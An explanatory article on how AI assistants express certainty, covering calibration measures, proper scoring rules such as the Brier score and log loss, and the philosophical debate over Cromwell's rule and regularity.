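# Should AI assistants ever state certainty, and which training losses decide that

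## What does it mean for an AI assistant to state certainty?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chat programs that run on large language models. A language model is a neural network that takes some text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. The program picks a piece, adds it to the text and repeats. Its answers sometimes include claims of certainty, such as "definitely", "impossible" or "I am 100% sure". Such claims seem to break Cromwell's rule, a principle from statistics that nothing should be given a probability of exactly 0 or 1 unless logic settles it. How often an assistant makes them depends partly on its training, and especially on the loss, a formula for grading the model's output that training adjusts the model to minimize.

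### Three places where certainty can appear

Suppose a user asks at what temperature water boils on the summit of Mount Everest. The answer is about 70 °C, because the air pressure there is about a third of that at sea level. An assistant that answers correctly can still show very different degrees of certainty, depending on how we measure it.

Token probability is the probability that the model computes for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. After "About", the token "70" might get a probability of 0.8 and "71" might get 0.07, while the rest of the vocabulary shares the remaining 0.13. Users normally don't see these numbers. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* that companies selling access to their models usually withhold these probabilities from programmers too.

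Stated confidence is a probability that the assistant writes in its answer. If the user then asks "How sure are you?", the assistant may reply "95%". It generates this figure as text, token by token, just as it generated the 70 before it.

Verbal certainty is the certainty that wording conveys. "It's definitely 70 °C" and "I think it's around 70 °C" give the same temperature with different degrees of certainty. A flat "Water boils at 70 °C there" also sounds certain because it contains no hedge. To put numbers on wording, researchers ask people how they read it. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) relies on a meta-analysis that gives the average reading of 35 common expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". A single phrase can also cover a range of confidence levels. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova,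 Birch and Ross (2026) asked crowdworkers for the lowest and highest confidence that a phrase could express, and for English phrases the two bounds were 23 percentage points apart on average. Japanese speakers also read strong phrases as weaker than speakers of the other six languages did. An assistant's "certainly" therefore has no single numerical value, even when the underlying model computes exact probabilities.

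### Why they can disagree

A model's token probabilities apply to particular strings, and many strings can express the same answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of France. The model can write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a whole sentence, and it is unclear how to turn the probabilities of those tokens into confidence that the answer is Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues sample many answers to the same question, group the ones that mean the same thing, and use the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence.

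When an assistant states its confidence as a number, that number has a token probability of its own. Suppose a user asks how sure the assistant is of its answer about Everest, and the model gives the token "100" a probability of 0.6, "95" a probability of 0.25 and "90" a probability of 0.15. If the program draws tokens at random according to these probabilities, it writes "100%" about six times out of ten. If it always takes the most probable token, it writes "100%" every time. The average of the numbers it might write, weighted by their probabilities, is about 97%. The 0.6 is the probability of writing "100", so it doesn't mean the assistant is 60% confident in its answer about Everest.

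A model's token probability can also be higher than its stated confidence. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training loss for the number tokens that state confidence. If a model's answers to some kind of question are right two times in three, this loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the token "67". A model that reached this ideal would have a token probability of 1 and a stated confidence of 67%, and these would not contradict each other.

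Token probabilities also depend on the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models on four question sets and computed the probability of the same answers' tokens after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after the question alone and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer, which also asked for a confidence figure. Across the 20 combinations of model and question set, the question-only average was below the model's accuracy in 18, and the average with the original prompt was above it in all 20. Reports of a model's "internal confidence" therefore need to specify the prompt used to measure it.

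In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared token probabilities with stated confidence in 30 open models and found that the two measures did not agree closely. The average correlation across questions was 0.135, where 0 would mean that the measures are unrelated and 1 that they rise and fall together perfectly. Part of the reason is that models tuned to follow instructions tended to produce values near the top on both measures, which leaves little variation to correlate.

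In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for a cause of this gap inside three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They fitted simple linear formulas to the models' internal activity to predict how often an answer was right and how much confidence the model stated. Both formulas worked to a useful degree, but they relied on nearly unrelated directions in that activity. The activity therefore contained information about likely errors, but the models made little use of it when generating a confidence figure.

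### Log odds and calibration

Probabilities near 1 look closer together than they are. The difference is easier to see in odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, or p/(1−p). Log odds here are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Probability | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 4.6 |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 to 1 | 9.2 |
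| 1 | no finite value | infinite |

Raising a stated probability from 0.99 to 0.9999 adds less than one percentage point but cuts the implied error rate from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand. In log odds, that increase is about as large as going from 0.5 to 0.99. A probability of 1 is infinitely far from every other probability on this scale, although in a chat window "100%" looks only slightly stronger than "99%".

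Researchers check whether stated probabilities can be trusted by measuring calibration, which is how closely the probabilities match how often the claims are true. If a well-calibrated assistant gives ten answers at 90%, about nine of them should be right. Ten answers are too few to establish calibration, since an assistant whose true rate is 90% will get all ten right about a third of the time. A single wrong answer given at 100% is enough to show that the figure was too high, but no number of right answers can prove that it was correct.

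The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, often ten groups of equal width, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If an assistant answers 100 questions, it might state 90% confidence in 60 of its answers and get 45 of those right. Its accuracy on them is 75%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15. If it states 60% confidence in the other 40 and gets 24 right, there is no gap. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the share of answers in each group, which is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

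ECE has two weaknesses that matter for claims of certainty. First, it does not reward a system for giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes a system that attaches 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The system is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. Many studies therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one. Second, ECE treats a gap at the ends of the scale the same as an equal gap in the middle. Answers given at 100% that are right 97% of the time add no more to ECE than answers given at 50% that are right 53% of the time, although in log odds the first gap is infinite and the second is tiny.

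Which measure of confidence is best calibrated depends on the task. Terranova and colleagues tested 23 open models on multiple-choice questions, where one token is the whole answer, and found that token probabilities were the best calibrated and stated percentages, which favoured multiples of 5, were the worst. When they removed the answer options and let a smaller set of models reply freely, token probabilities did worse than hedged wording, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.54 against 0.49. Reasoning before answering can also make token probabilities less well calibrated. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a model's written reasoning had usually reached a conclusion before the final answer, so the answer tokens mostly repeated it. The answers were right 63% of the time, and the token probabilities had an ECE of 0.36,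 about what one would expect if nearly all of them were close to 1.

### What training grades

Training adjusts a model to lower a loss or to raise a grade called a reward. Some losses and rewards contain a scoring rule, a formula for grading a stated probability against what turned out to be true. A scoring rule is proper if reporting the probability one actually believes scores at least as well, on average, as reporting any other, and strictly proper if every other report scores worse on average.

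Some sensible-looking formulas reward exaggeration. Suppose an assistant's answers are right 70% of the time, and the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The average penalty is 0.42 if the assistant says 70% but only 0.30 if it says 100%, so training on this penalty would push the assistant to overstate its certainty. Log loss and the Brier score, the two most common rules in machine learning, are both strictly proper, which means the average penalty is lowest only when the stated probability is the true one, though they treat the ends of the scale very differently. Under either rule, 100% is still the best thing to say if the answers really are right every time.

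Developers train an assistant in stages, with a different objective at each stage. In pretraining, the first and largest, the model reads an enormous body of text and predicts each next token. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the objective as maximising the log probability of the token that came next, which is the same as minimising log loss. Log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, but here it scores token probabilities against what somebody wrote. If most pages that mention boiling water give 100 °C and leave out the altitude, the loss favours "100 °C" after similar sentences.

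According to *Controllable AI* (2026), the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, uses the same kind of loss on a much smaller, selected set of example answers. It therefore rewards the model for imitating those answers more closely, including their tone. If the examples state facts without hedging, the model learns to do the same, whether or not it would have got those facts right by itself. ConfTuner is an unusual kind of fine-tuning because its loss compares the model's confidence figure with whether its answer is correct.

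Reinforcement learning grades whole answers that the model itself has produced. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes two main forms, one that rewards outputs people prefer and one that rewards outputs that pass an automatic check, as in mathematics or programming. In the first, a separate reward model usually scores the answers (*Who Put the I in AI?*, 2026), so wording matters to the extent that it affects the score. The second often uses a correctness reward, which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) observes that under such grading "I don't know" never scores better than a guess. A correctness reward also doesn't depend on the assistant's stated confidence, so the same answer gets the same reward whether the assistant says "100%" or "55%". Developers who want stated confidence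 to affect the reward have to add a calibration reward, which grades it with a scoring rule.

Studies disagree about whether the later stages of training improve the calibration of stated confidence. Zhang and colleagues found it worse calibrated in instruction-tuned models than in models fresh from pretraining, with an ECE of 0.287 against 0.191. Terranova and colleagues found the reverse, which they attributed to tuned models being better at following instructions and producing the requested format. The results may differ because Zhang and colleagues first showed their pretrained models two worked examples of the format, which would have reduced the tuned models' advantage.

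### Where Cromwell's rule applies

The statistician Dennis Lindley named the rule after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 wrote to the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland asking its members to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley was concerned with learning. Evidence moves log odds by finite amounts, so someone who starts out certain, with infinite log odds, stays certain whatever happens. The advice assumes a person with one set of beliefs, who can apply it to all of them at once.

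For an assistant, the rule could apply to the token probabilities or to the confidence stated in the written answer. A model can leave some token probability on "71" and "100" and still write that water on Everest boils at 70 °C "without any doubt". It can also put nearly all its token probability on "67%" when it states a cautious confidence. Log loss, which is used for most of the training, acts on the token probabilities, but the reader sees only the written answer. A loss that keeps token probabilities away from 0 and 1 therefore doesn't guarantee that the answer will avoid stating certainty.

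## Is a probability of exactly 0 or 1 ever reasonable?

Cromwell wrote his letter on 3 August 1650, when his army was outside Edinburgh. The Church of Scotland, or Kirk, supported the return of Charles II, whose father the English had executed the year before. *Cromwell's Law*, a page from the University of Cambridge's Understanding Uncertainty project on risk, explains that the Kirk believed it was acting on the Word of God and that Cromwell wanted its members to consider that they might be wrong.

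Lindley's best-known example for his rule is the old joke that the moon is made of green cheese. He advised giving this a small probability, perhaps one in a million, since otherwise astronauts returning with samples of the cheese "will leave you unmoved". His rule makes an exception for logic, so 2 + 2 = 4 may have probability 1.

### What evidence does to a 0

Bayes' theorem is the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds. For a claim H and evidence E,

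odds of H after E = odds of H before E × [P(E given H) ÷ P(E given not H)]

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose someone gives the theory that the moon is made of cheese a probability of one in a million, or odds of 1 to 999,999. Astronauts then return with cheese, which we can suppose is a billion times more likely if the theory is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds by a billion gives about 1,000 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. If the starting probability is 0, the odds are also 0, and multiplying them by a billion leaves them at 0, however many missions return with cheese.

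A probability of 1 behaves in the same way. Someone who is 99.9999% sure that the moon is not cheese drops to 0.1% after the mission, because the evidence divides their odds by a billion. Someone who is 100% sure has infinite odds, which are still infinite after that division. If something happens that this person's beliefs rule out, Bayes' theorem requires dividing 0 by 0 and gives no answer. Log loss similarly discourages a probability of 0 in training, because the loss is infinite if the event then happens.

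Two people who see the same evidence can also disagree forever if one of them starts with a probability of 0. Suppose a stranger has two fair coins and one with heads on both sides, picks one and starts tossing it. An onlooker who thinks the stranger picked at random starts with odds of 1 to 2 on the two-headed coin. Each head doubles those odds, so they reach 4 to 1, or 80%, after three heads and more than 500,000 to 1 after twenty. A second onlooker is certain that the stranger picked a fair coin, so they give the two-headed coin a probability of 0, and no number of heads will change that.

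### Are 0 and 1 probabilities at all?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the dangers of AI, goes further in *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, his essay on Read the Sequences. He argues that 0 and 1 aren't probabilities at all, just as infinity isn't a real number. Probabilities can also be written as odds or log odds without losing any information. On the log-odds scale, the distance between two degrees of confidence is the amount of evidence needed to move from one to the other. The cheese theory starts at −13.8, and the astronauts' samples add 20.7, bringing it to 6.9. Each head from the stranger's coin adds 0.7. Probabilities of 0 and 1 lie at minus and plus infinity, so no finite amount of evidence reaches them. Even a die isn't certain to show a number from 1 to 6, since it could land on its edge or a meteor could hit it.

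The log-odds argument has a gap, because a single observation can carry infinite evidence. One tail takes the odds on the two-headed coin straight to 0, since a two-headed coin can't land tails. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* closes the gap by requiring that the observations involve finite probabilities, which means that no hypothesis may give any observation a probability of exactly 0. That condition is Cromwell's rule again, applied to the evidence, so the argument shows what the rule implies but doesn't give someone who doubts the rule a reason to accept it.

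There is a good reason to accept the condition in practice, which is that people misread coins. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey worked out how to learn from an observation that one isn't sure of. Suppose the first onlooker has seen three heads and then glimpses what looks like a tail, and is 99.9% sure of it. If it was a tail, the probability of the two-headed coin is 0. If it was really a fourth head, the probability is 8/9, or 88.9%. Jeffrey's rule averages the two:

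0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 0.889 = 0.0009

The two-headed coin keeps a probability of about 0.09%, and a run of further heads could still revive it.

Yudkowsky's readers replied that probability theory can't do without 0 and 1. The probability that it will either rain or not rain tomorrow has to be 1, and the probability that it will do both has to be 0, or the rules for adding probabilities break down. Yudkowsky concedes that mathematicians would have to rederive some theorems without this assumption, which has no obvious replacement. Another reply points to conditional probability. The probability of A given A is P(A) ÷ P(A), which is 1 whatever A is. Yudkowsky has answered that this is only a ratio of two probabilities, not the probability of any proposition. But under the usual way of learning, a person who finds out that A is true takes the probability of A given A as the new probability of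 A, so A's new probability is 1. His answer therefore works only for someone who learns by Jeffrey's rule or something like it.

Changing to the odds scale doesn't settle the matter either, because adding infinity as an endpoint gives every probability from 0 to 1 inclusive its own odds. The replies refute the claim in Yudkowsky's title, since a usable theory of probability contains both 0 and 1. The examples about rain and about A given A don't contradict Cromwell's rule, because Lindley exempted statements that logic settles. But some readers also gave an example that logic doesn't settle, a golf ball landing on one exact point, which has probability 0 in standard probability theory.

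### The debate over regularity

Continuous quantities, such as the golf ball's position, are a harder problem for Cromwell's rule because they give some claims about the physical world a probability of 0. Suppose someone throws a dart at a line one metre long, and it is equally likely to land anywhere on the line. It has a 1% chance of landing within a given centimetre and a 0.1% chance of landing within a given millimetre. The exact midpoint lies inside arbitrarily short stretches of the line, so its probability must be smaller than every positive number. Among the real numbers, that leaves only 0. The same is true of every other point on the line, so wherever the dart lands, an event with probability 0 has happened.

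Philosophers use the term "regularity" for the principle that anything possible has a probability above 0. Its plausibility depends on what "possible" means. In *Staying Regular?*, Hájek rejects the weakest sense, in which anything that breaks no law of logic is possible. "Clinton is the number 17" breaks no law of logic, but a rational person may still give it probability 0. He also rejects a version that covers every way the world could have been. The world could have contained no thinking beings, but anyone who considers that possibility is thinking, and so may give it probability 0. He finds the principle most plausible when applied to whatever a person isn't already certain is false, but argues that even this version fails.

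Defenders of regularity usually cite two works from 1980. David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, wanted a person to be able to learn anything that could be true. Learning B by the usual formula means dividing by the probability of B, which is impossible if that probability is 0. He also made Lindley's point about the astronauts, that someone who started with a 0 in the wrong place "would stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions no matter what the evidence". In the other work, Brian Skyrms made a betting argument, versions of which John Kemeny and Abner Shimony had published in 1955. If a claim has probability 0, a promise to pay a dollar if it turns out true is worth nothing, so giving that promise away should count as a fair deal. But the giver may lose a dollar and can't gain anything.

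Lewis knew about cases like the dart and answered that probabilities need not be real numbers. In the 1960s the mathematician Abraham Robinson had constructed the hyperreals, a number system that includes infinitesimals, which are greater than 0 but smaller than every positive real number. If the probability of hitting the midpoint is infinitesimal, it is still above 0, as regularity requires.

Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that infinitesimals don't help with an infinite series of coin tosses. *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (Easwaran, 2014) sets out the argument with two fair coins. One person tosses the first coin once a second forever, starting at second 1, and another person does the same with the second coin, starting at second 2. Let p be the probability that the first coin always lands heads.

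- The second coin's probability of always landing heads should also be p, since it goes through the same kind of series and only starts a second later.
- The first coin's tosses from second 2 onwards happen at exactly the same times as the second coin's. The probability that they are all heads should therefore be p too.
- But for the first coin to land heads every time, it must land heads at second 1 and at every later toss. The probability of that is half of p.

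So p equals half of p, which is true only if p is 0. The calculation uses only basic arithmetic, which also works for infinitesimals. A defender of regularity has to deny one of the steps, and some do. Howson (2017), in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, holds that the argument is mistaken and that, once corrected, it refutes the assumption that shifting such a series in time leaves its probabilities unchanged. Parker (2018), in *Symmetry arguments against regular probability*, replies that this objection fails. Someone can therefore still keep regularity by accepting that a series of tosses changes its probability when it starts a second later, although nothing about the coin has changed.

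Hájek has a more general objection. Whatever numbers one allows as probabilities, one can imagine a set of possibilities that outnumbers them, so some possibility must get 0. If the probabilities are real numbers, the dart is a counterexample to regularity. If they are hyperreals, one can imagine a dart thrown at a line of hyperreal points. He compares this to an arms race and cites Alexander Pruss's proof that the opponent of regularity can always win it.

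Easwaran also doubts that anyone could have an infinitesimal degree of belief in an ordinary claim. If a person's beliefs depend on physical facts, and real numbers can describe all those facts, then some function must map real numbers to the person's degrees of belief. But we can't prove from the usual axioms of set theory that any function from real numbers to infinitesimals exists unless we add the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain objects exist without giving a way to construct them. Easwaran finds it implausible that the link between brains and beliefs is that complicated.

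He then answers the arguments for regularity. He replies to Lewis's worry about dividing by 0 that conditional probability needn't be a ratio. Karl Popper and others treated it as basic, which allows a person to learn something that had probability 0. He replies to Skyrms that a sensible person can use the list of possibilities as a tiebreaker, and so reject a deal worth exactly 0 on average if it can lose but can't win. He answers the charge of stubbornness by pointing out that, on Popper's approach, a person can come to believe a claim that had probability 0, provided that the evidence for it also had probability 0. An exact measurement of the dart's position would be such evidence. If nobody can ever make an exact measurement, then nothing could distinguish the midpoint from its neighbours, and it isn't stubborn to keep giving it probability 0.

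These replies show that regularity isn't a universal law, but the last one doesn't help a person who gives the cheese theory a probability of 0. There is some positive probability, however small, that astronauts will return with cheese. When evidence has a positive probability, every account of conditional probability in this debate agrees with the ordinary formula, and a claim that starts at 0 stays there. So Lewis's charge of stubbornness holds for any claim that ordinary evidence could support, which is the kind Lindley had in mind, but not for exact values on a continuous scale.

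Even on such a scale, it matters which claims get probability 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes someone who spreads their belief evenly over every possible bias of a coin, from "never lands heads" to "always lands heads". The claim that the coin is exactly fair then gets probability 0, which seems coherent, but no finite number of tosses will raise it. Suppose the person instead gives an exactly fair coin a probability of 0.5, spreads the other 0.5 evenly, and then sees 50 heads in 100 tosses. That result has a probability of about 8% with a fair coin and about 1% if every bias is equally likely, so the probability that the coin is fair rises to about 89%. A person who thinks the coin might be exactly fair therefore needs to give that possibility some probability in advance. Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization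 Problems*, recommends something similar. He observes that infinite tosses and continuous spinners don't come up in scientific practice, and argues that ordinary probabilities can handle the cases that do if they are chosen to be regular enough.

Allowing zeros also causes a problem. Hájek imagines a free ticket that pays a million dollars if the dart hits the exact midpoint. Its expected value is 0, so standard decision theory rates it no higher than no ticket at all, although it can only benefit its owner. He concludes that the standard theory needs changing. In *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?* he argues that regularity also conflicts with the Bayesian theory of rational action, so a conventional Bayesian can't avoid the problem by keeping regularity.

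### Can a reasoner who makes mistakes be certain of logic?

No observation could change the fact that 53 is prime, so Lindley's reason for caution doesn't seem to apply to "53 is prime". But people still have to work out that it is prime. They can do this by checking that 2, 3, 5 and 7 don't divide it exactly, which is enough because the next prime is 11 and 11 × 11 is more than 53. Anyone can get a division wrong or forget a case. To many people, 51, 57 and 91 look just as prime, but they are 3 × 17, 3 × 19 and 7 × 13. A person's confidence that 53 is prime therefore depends on whether they checked it correctly, which is an ordinary fact about the world rather than a matter of logic.

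Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this kind of doubt. It gives every logical truth a probability of 1, including theorems that nobody has proved yet, so it describes a reasoner with unlimited time who never makes a mistake. Lindley's exemption is sound for such a reasoner, but it doesn't give anyone else a reliable way to recognise the statements that deserve a probability of 1. Some of these statements may be so simple that nobody could get them wrong. For example, it is hard to see how someone who understands "all bachelors are bachelors" could be mistaken about it. But people can be wrong about "53 is prime", and they are much more likely to be wrong about a long calculation.

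*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) develops a theory of probability for reasoners with limited time. It considers algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise them each day, while a separate process slowly proves theorems from a fixed set of axioms. One can think of each probability as the market price of a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. An algorithm is a logical inductor if no reasonably fast betting program can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited amount.

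Over time, each price approaches a limit. The non-dogmatism theorem shows that this limit is above 0 if the axioms don't disprove the statement, and below 1 if they don't prove it. To see why, suppose the price of a statement that the axioms never disprove sank towards 0. A program could buy one share when the price fell below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. All the shares together would cost less than a dollar. But the number of shares would grow without limit, and each would be worth a dollar if the statement were true, which the axioms never rule out. The program would be exploiting the prices, so the price can't sink to 0. The opposite bet keeps the price of an unproved statement away from 1.

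The theorem doesn't restrict the probabilities on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues show that an algorithm can set every probability to 0 on day 23 and still count as a logical inductor, because one day of bad prices allows only a limited profit. They say that logical inductors don't obey Cromwell's rule. The inductors do obey a weaker version, in which a wrong 0 must not last. A limit above 0 is also useful for learning. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) points out that when an undecided statement has a probability above 0, one can easily work out what would follow if it were true, whereas a dogmatic 0 can cause problems. Lewis had the same worry about dividing by 0.

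This theory gives a partial answer about "53 is prime". The axioms of arithmetic prove the statement, so its probability approaches 1, and Lindley's exemption holds in the long run. Before the proof is found, the probability can reasonably be lower. But the theory assumes that the theorem-proving process never makes an error, so it doesn't apply to a reasoner who has finished thinking and reached the wrong answer.

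### When the argument itself may be wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg dealt with mistaken reasoning in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper about very small risks of very large disasters. A scientific argument might put the chance of some disaster at one in a billion. That is the chance if the argument is sound, and arguments sometimes contain faulty theories, bad models or slips in calculation. For a disaster X and an argument A, the overall probability is

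P(X) = P(X given A is sound) × P(A is sound) + P(X given A is flawed) × P(A is flawed)

Suppose that one such argument in a thousand is flawed. The first product is then just under one in a billion. The second depends on how likely the disaster would be if the argument turned out to be worthless:

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | about 1 in 2,000 |
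| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

In the first three rows, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Making the argument's own risk figure a thousand times smaller, or even exactly 0, would therefore barely change the totals.

The essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* applies this idea to a debate about whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could destroy the world. Everyone in the debate put the chance below one in a million, and several people put it far lower because cosmic rays have long been causing similar collisions in huge numbers. That argument is strong, but a figure such as one in a trillion trillion would also require near certainty that the argument contains no mistake.

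The last row of the table matters just as much, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. The same essay gives the example of Bob, who holds one of a million lottery tickets and so seems to have a one-in-a-million chance of winning. The lottery might be rigged, which would make that calculation wrong, but there is no more reason to think it is rigged for Bob than for anyone else, so his chance remains about one in a million. The limit on confidence therefore depends on what one would believe without the argument, and it can be reasonable to be more than 99.9% confident of something even if one argument in a thousand is flawed.

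The same formula works for arithmetic. Suppose someone checks by division whether 53 is prime, and one such check in a thousand goes wrong. About half of the odd numbers around 53 are prime, so if a failed check provides no information, there is about an even chance that the number isn't prime. That leaves a doubt of 0.001 × 0.5, so a reasonable confidence is about 99.95%. If a second, equally reliable check uses a different method, the chance that both went wrong is one in a million, provided they share no cause of error, such as misreading the number at the start.

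## Why does log loss punish false certainty without limit when the Brier score does not?

A single check justifies about 99.95% confidence that 53 is prime. An assistant that says "100%" instead overstates its confidence by 0.05 percentage points. On average, this adds almost nothing to its Brier score but makes its log loss infinite. Both rules are strictly proper, but they penalize a small exaggeration by different amounts, and the difference grows without limit as the stated probability approaches 0 or 1.

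If the assistant gives a claim probability q, the losses are:

| | Claim is true | Claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | (1 − q)² | q² |
| Log loss | −ln q | −ln(1 − q) |

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the Brier score to a 1950 paper by Brier and log loss at least as far back as a 1952 paper by Good. They define the Brier score as the sum of the squared differences between forecast and result over all possible outcomes. For a true-or-false claim, this sum is exactly twice the figures given here.

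A wrong answer costs this much:

| Stated probability | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.6 |
| 0.999999 | 0.999998 | 13.8 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

The Brier score can't exceed 1, and a wrong answer given with 90% confidence already scores 0.81. Log loss for a wrong answer rises by 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, each time the assistant cuts its implied chance of error to a tenth, so it has no upper limit.

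### Honest reports and the cost of rounding

Suppose the assistant makes many claims of the same kind, and a fraction p of them are true. If it gives each one probability q, its average Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, and (q − p)² is 0 only if q equals p. The assistant therefore gets the lowest average loss by reporting p, and any other report adds (q − p)² to that loss.

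Its average log loss is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

As q changes, the slope of this expression is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q). The slope is negative when q is below p, 0 when they are equal and positive when q is above p, so p is again the best report. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, use essentially this proof to justify a reward based on log loss, with which they train a language model to state its confidence. Subtracting the average loss of an honest report leaves the extra cost of reporting q:

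p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

Now suppose that 999 claims in 1,000 are true, so the honest report is 0.999.

| Report | Extra Brier cost | Extra log cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |
| 0.9999 | 0.00000081 | 0.0014 |
| 1 | 0.000001 | infinite |

The log loss penalty in the last row is infinite because the formula divides 0.001 by 0. Under the Brier score, rounding down to 99% adds 81 times the penalty of rounding up to 100%. If an assistant can state only whole percentages, the Brier score makes "100%" its best report whenever it is more than 99.5% sure. Under log loss, "100%" is the best report only if there is no chance of error.

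The log loss for claiming certainty is infinite on average, but in any given run of answers it is infinite only if the run contains an error. If 99.9% of an assistant's answers are right, a run of 100 answers contains no errors about 90% of the time. In a run without errors, saying "100%" every time gives the lowest possible loss under both log loss and the Brier score.

No scoring rule with a bounded penalty could penalize this kind of rounding heavily. Foster and Hart (2026) show in *Proper Calibeating* that under any bounded proper scoring rule, the extra penalty for a wrong report is at most a constant times the report's distance from the truth, so the penalty must shrink as the rounding error does. This result does not apply to log loss because log loss is unbounded.

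The spherical score is another well-known bounded rule. For a stated probability q, it gives a reward of q/√(q² + (1 − q)²) if the claim is true and (1 − q)/√(q² + (1 − q)²) if it is false. When the true probability is 0.999, rounding up to 1 lowers the average reward by about 0.0000005.

The same contrast appears when there are many possible outcomes. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 100 options, where the correct probabilities are 0.901 for one option and 0.001 for each of the others. Suppose a model puts all its probability on the leading option, even though that option is wrong almost 10% of the time. Compared with giving the correct probabilities, this lowers the expected Brier score, written as a reward, only from 0.812 to 0.802 and the expected spherical score from 0.9011 to 0.9010, but it lowers the expected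 log score from −0.78 to minus infinity.

### Decision thresholds

Plotting the average loss of an honest report against p shows where the difference comes from. For the Brier score, this loss is p(1 − p), an arch that is 0 at both ends and 0.25 in the middle. Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that such a curve determines the whole scoring rule. The losses for a report q are given by the straight line that touches the arch at q. The line's height at p = 0 is the loss if the claim is false, and its height at p = 1 is the loss if the claim is true. At q = 0.9, for example, the arch is 0.09 high and has a slope of −0.8, so the line's height is 0.81 at p = 0 and 0.01 at p = 1, as the formulas require.

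The gap between the line and the arch at p is the extra average loss from reporting q instead of p. It is never negative, because the arch bends downwards and the line never goes below it. Foster and Hart give a short proof that every proper rule has a curve of this kind. For any fixed report, the average loss is a straight line in p. The honest loss is the lowest of these lines at each point, and the lower edge of a set of straight lines can't bend upwards.

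The Brier arch has a slope of −1 at its right end, so the line that touches it there reaches a height of only 1 on the left side. The curve for log loss, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), is also an arch, but it gets steeper without limit toward either end. As the point where a line touches this arch moves toward p = 1, the line's height on the left side therefore grows without limit.

The bend in the arch also has a practical meaning. Suppose someone asks an assistant whether a mushroom is edible and will eat it if the stated probability p is above some threshold t. Let the loss from eating a poisonous mushroom be t and the loss from throwing away an edible one be 1 − t. The average loss is then (1 − p)t from eating the mushroom and p(1 − t) from throwing it away, so eating is the better choice exactly when p is above t. For a person who thinks poisoning is 9,999 times as bad as a wasted mushroom,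 the right threshold is 0.9999.

The assistant doesn't know which threshold its reader has, so we can average over readers and give each threshold t a weight w(t). If the mushroom is poisonous, everyone whose threshold is below q eats it. If it is edible, everyone whose threshold is above q wastes it. The losses are

claim false: ∫ t w(t) dt, from 0 to q

claim true: ∫ (1 − t) w(t) dt, from q to 1

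With a constant weight of 2, these integrals equal q² and (1 − q)², which is the Brier score. With weight 1/(t(1 − t)), they equal −ln(1 − q) and −ln q, which is log loss.

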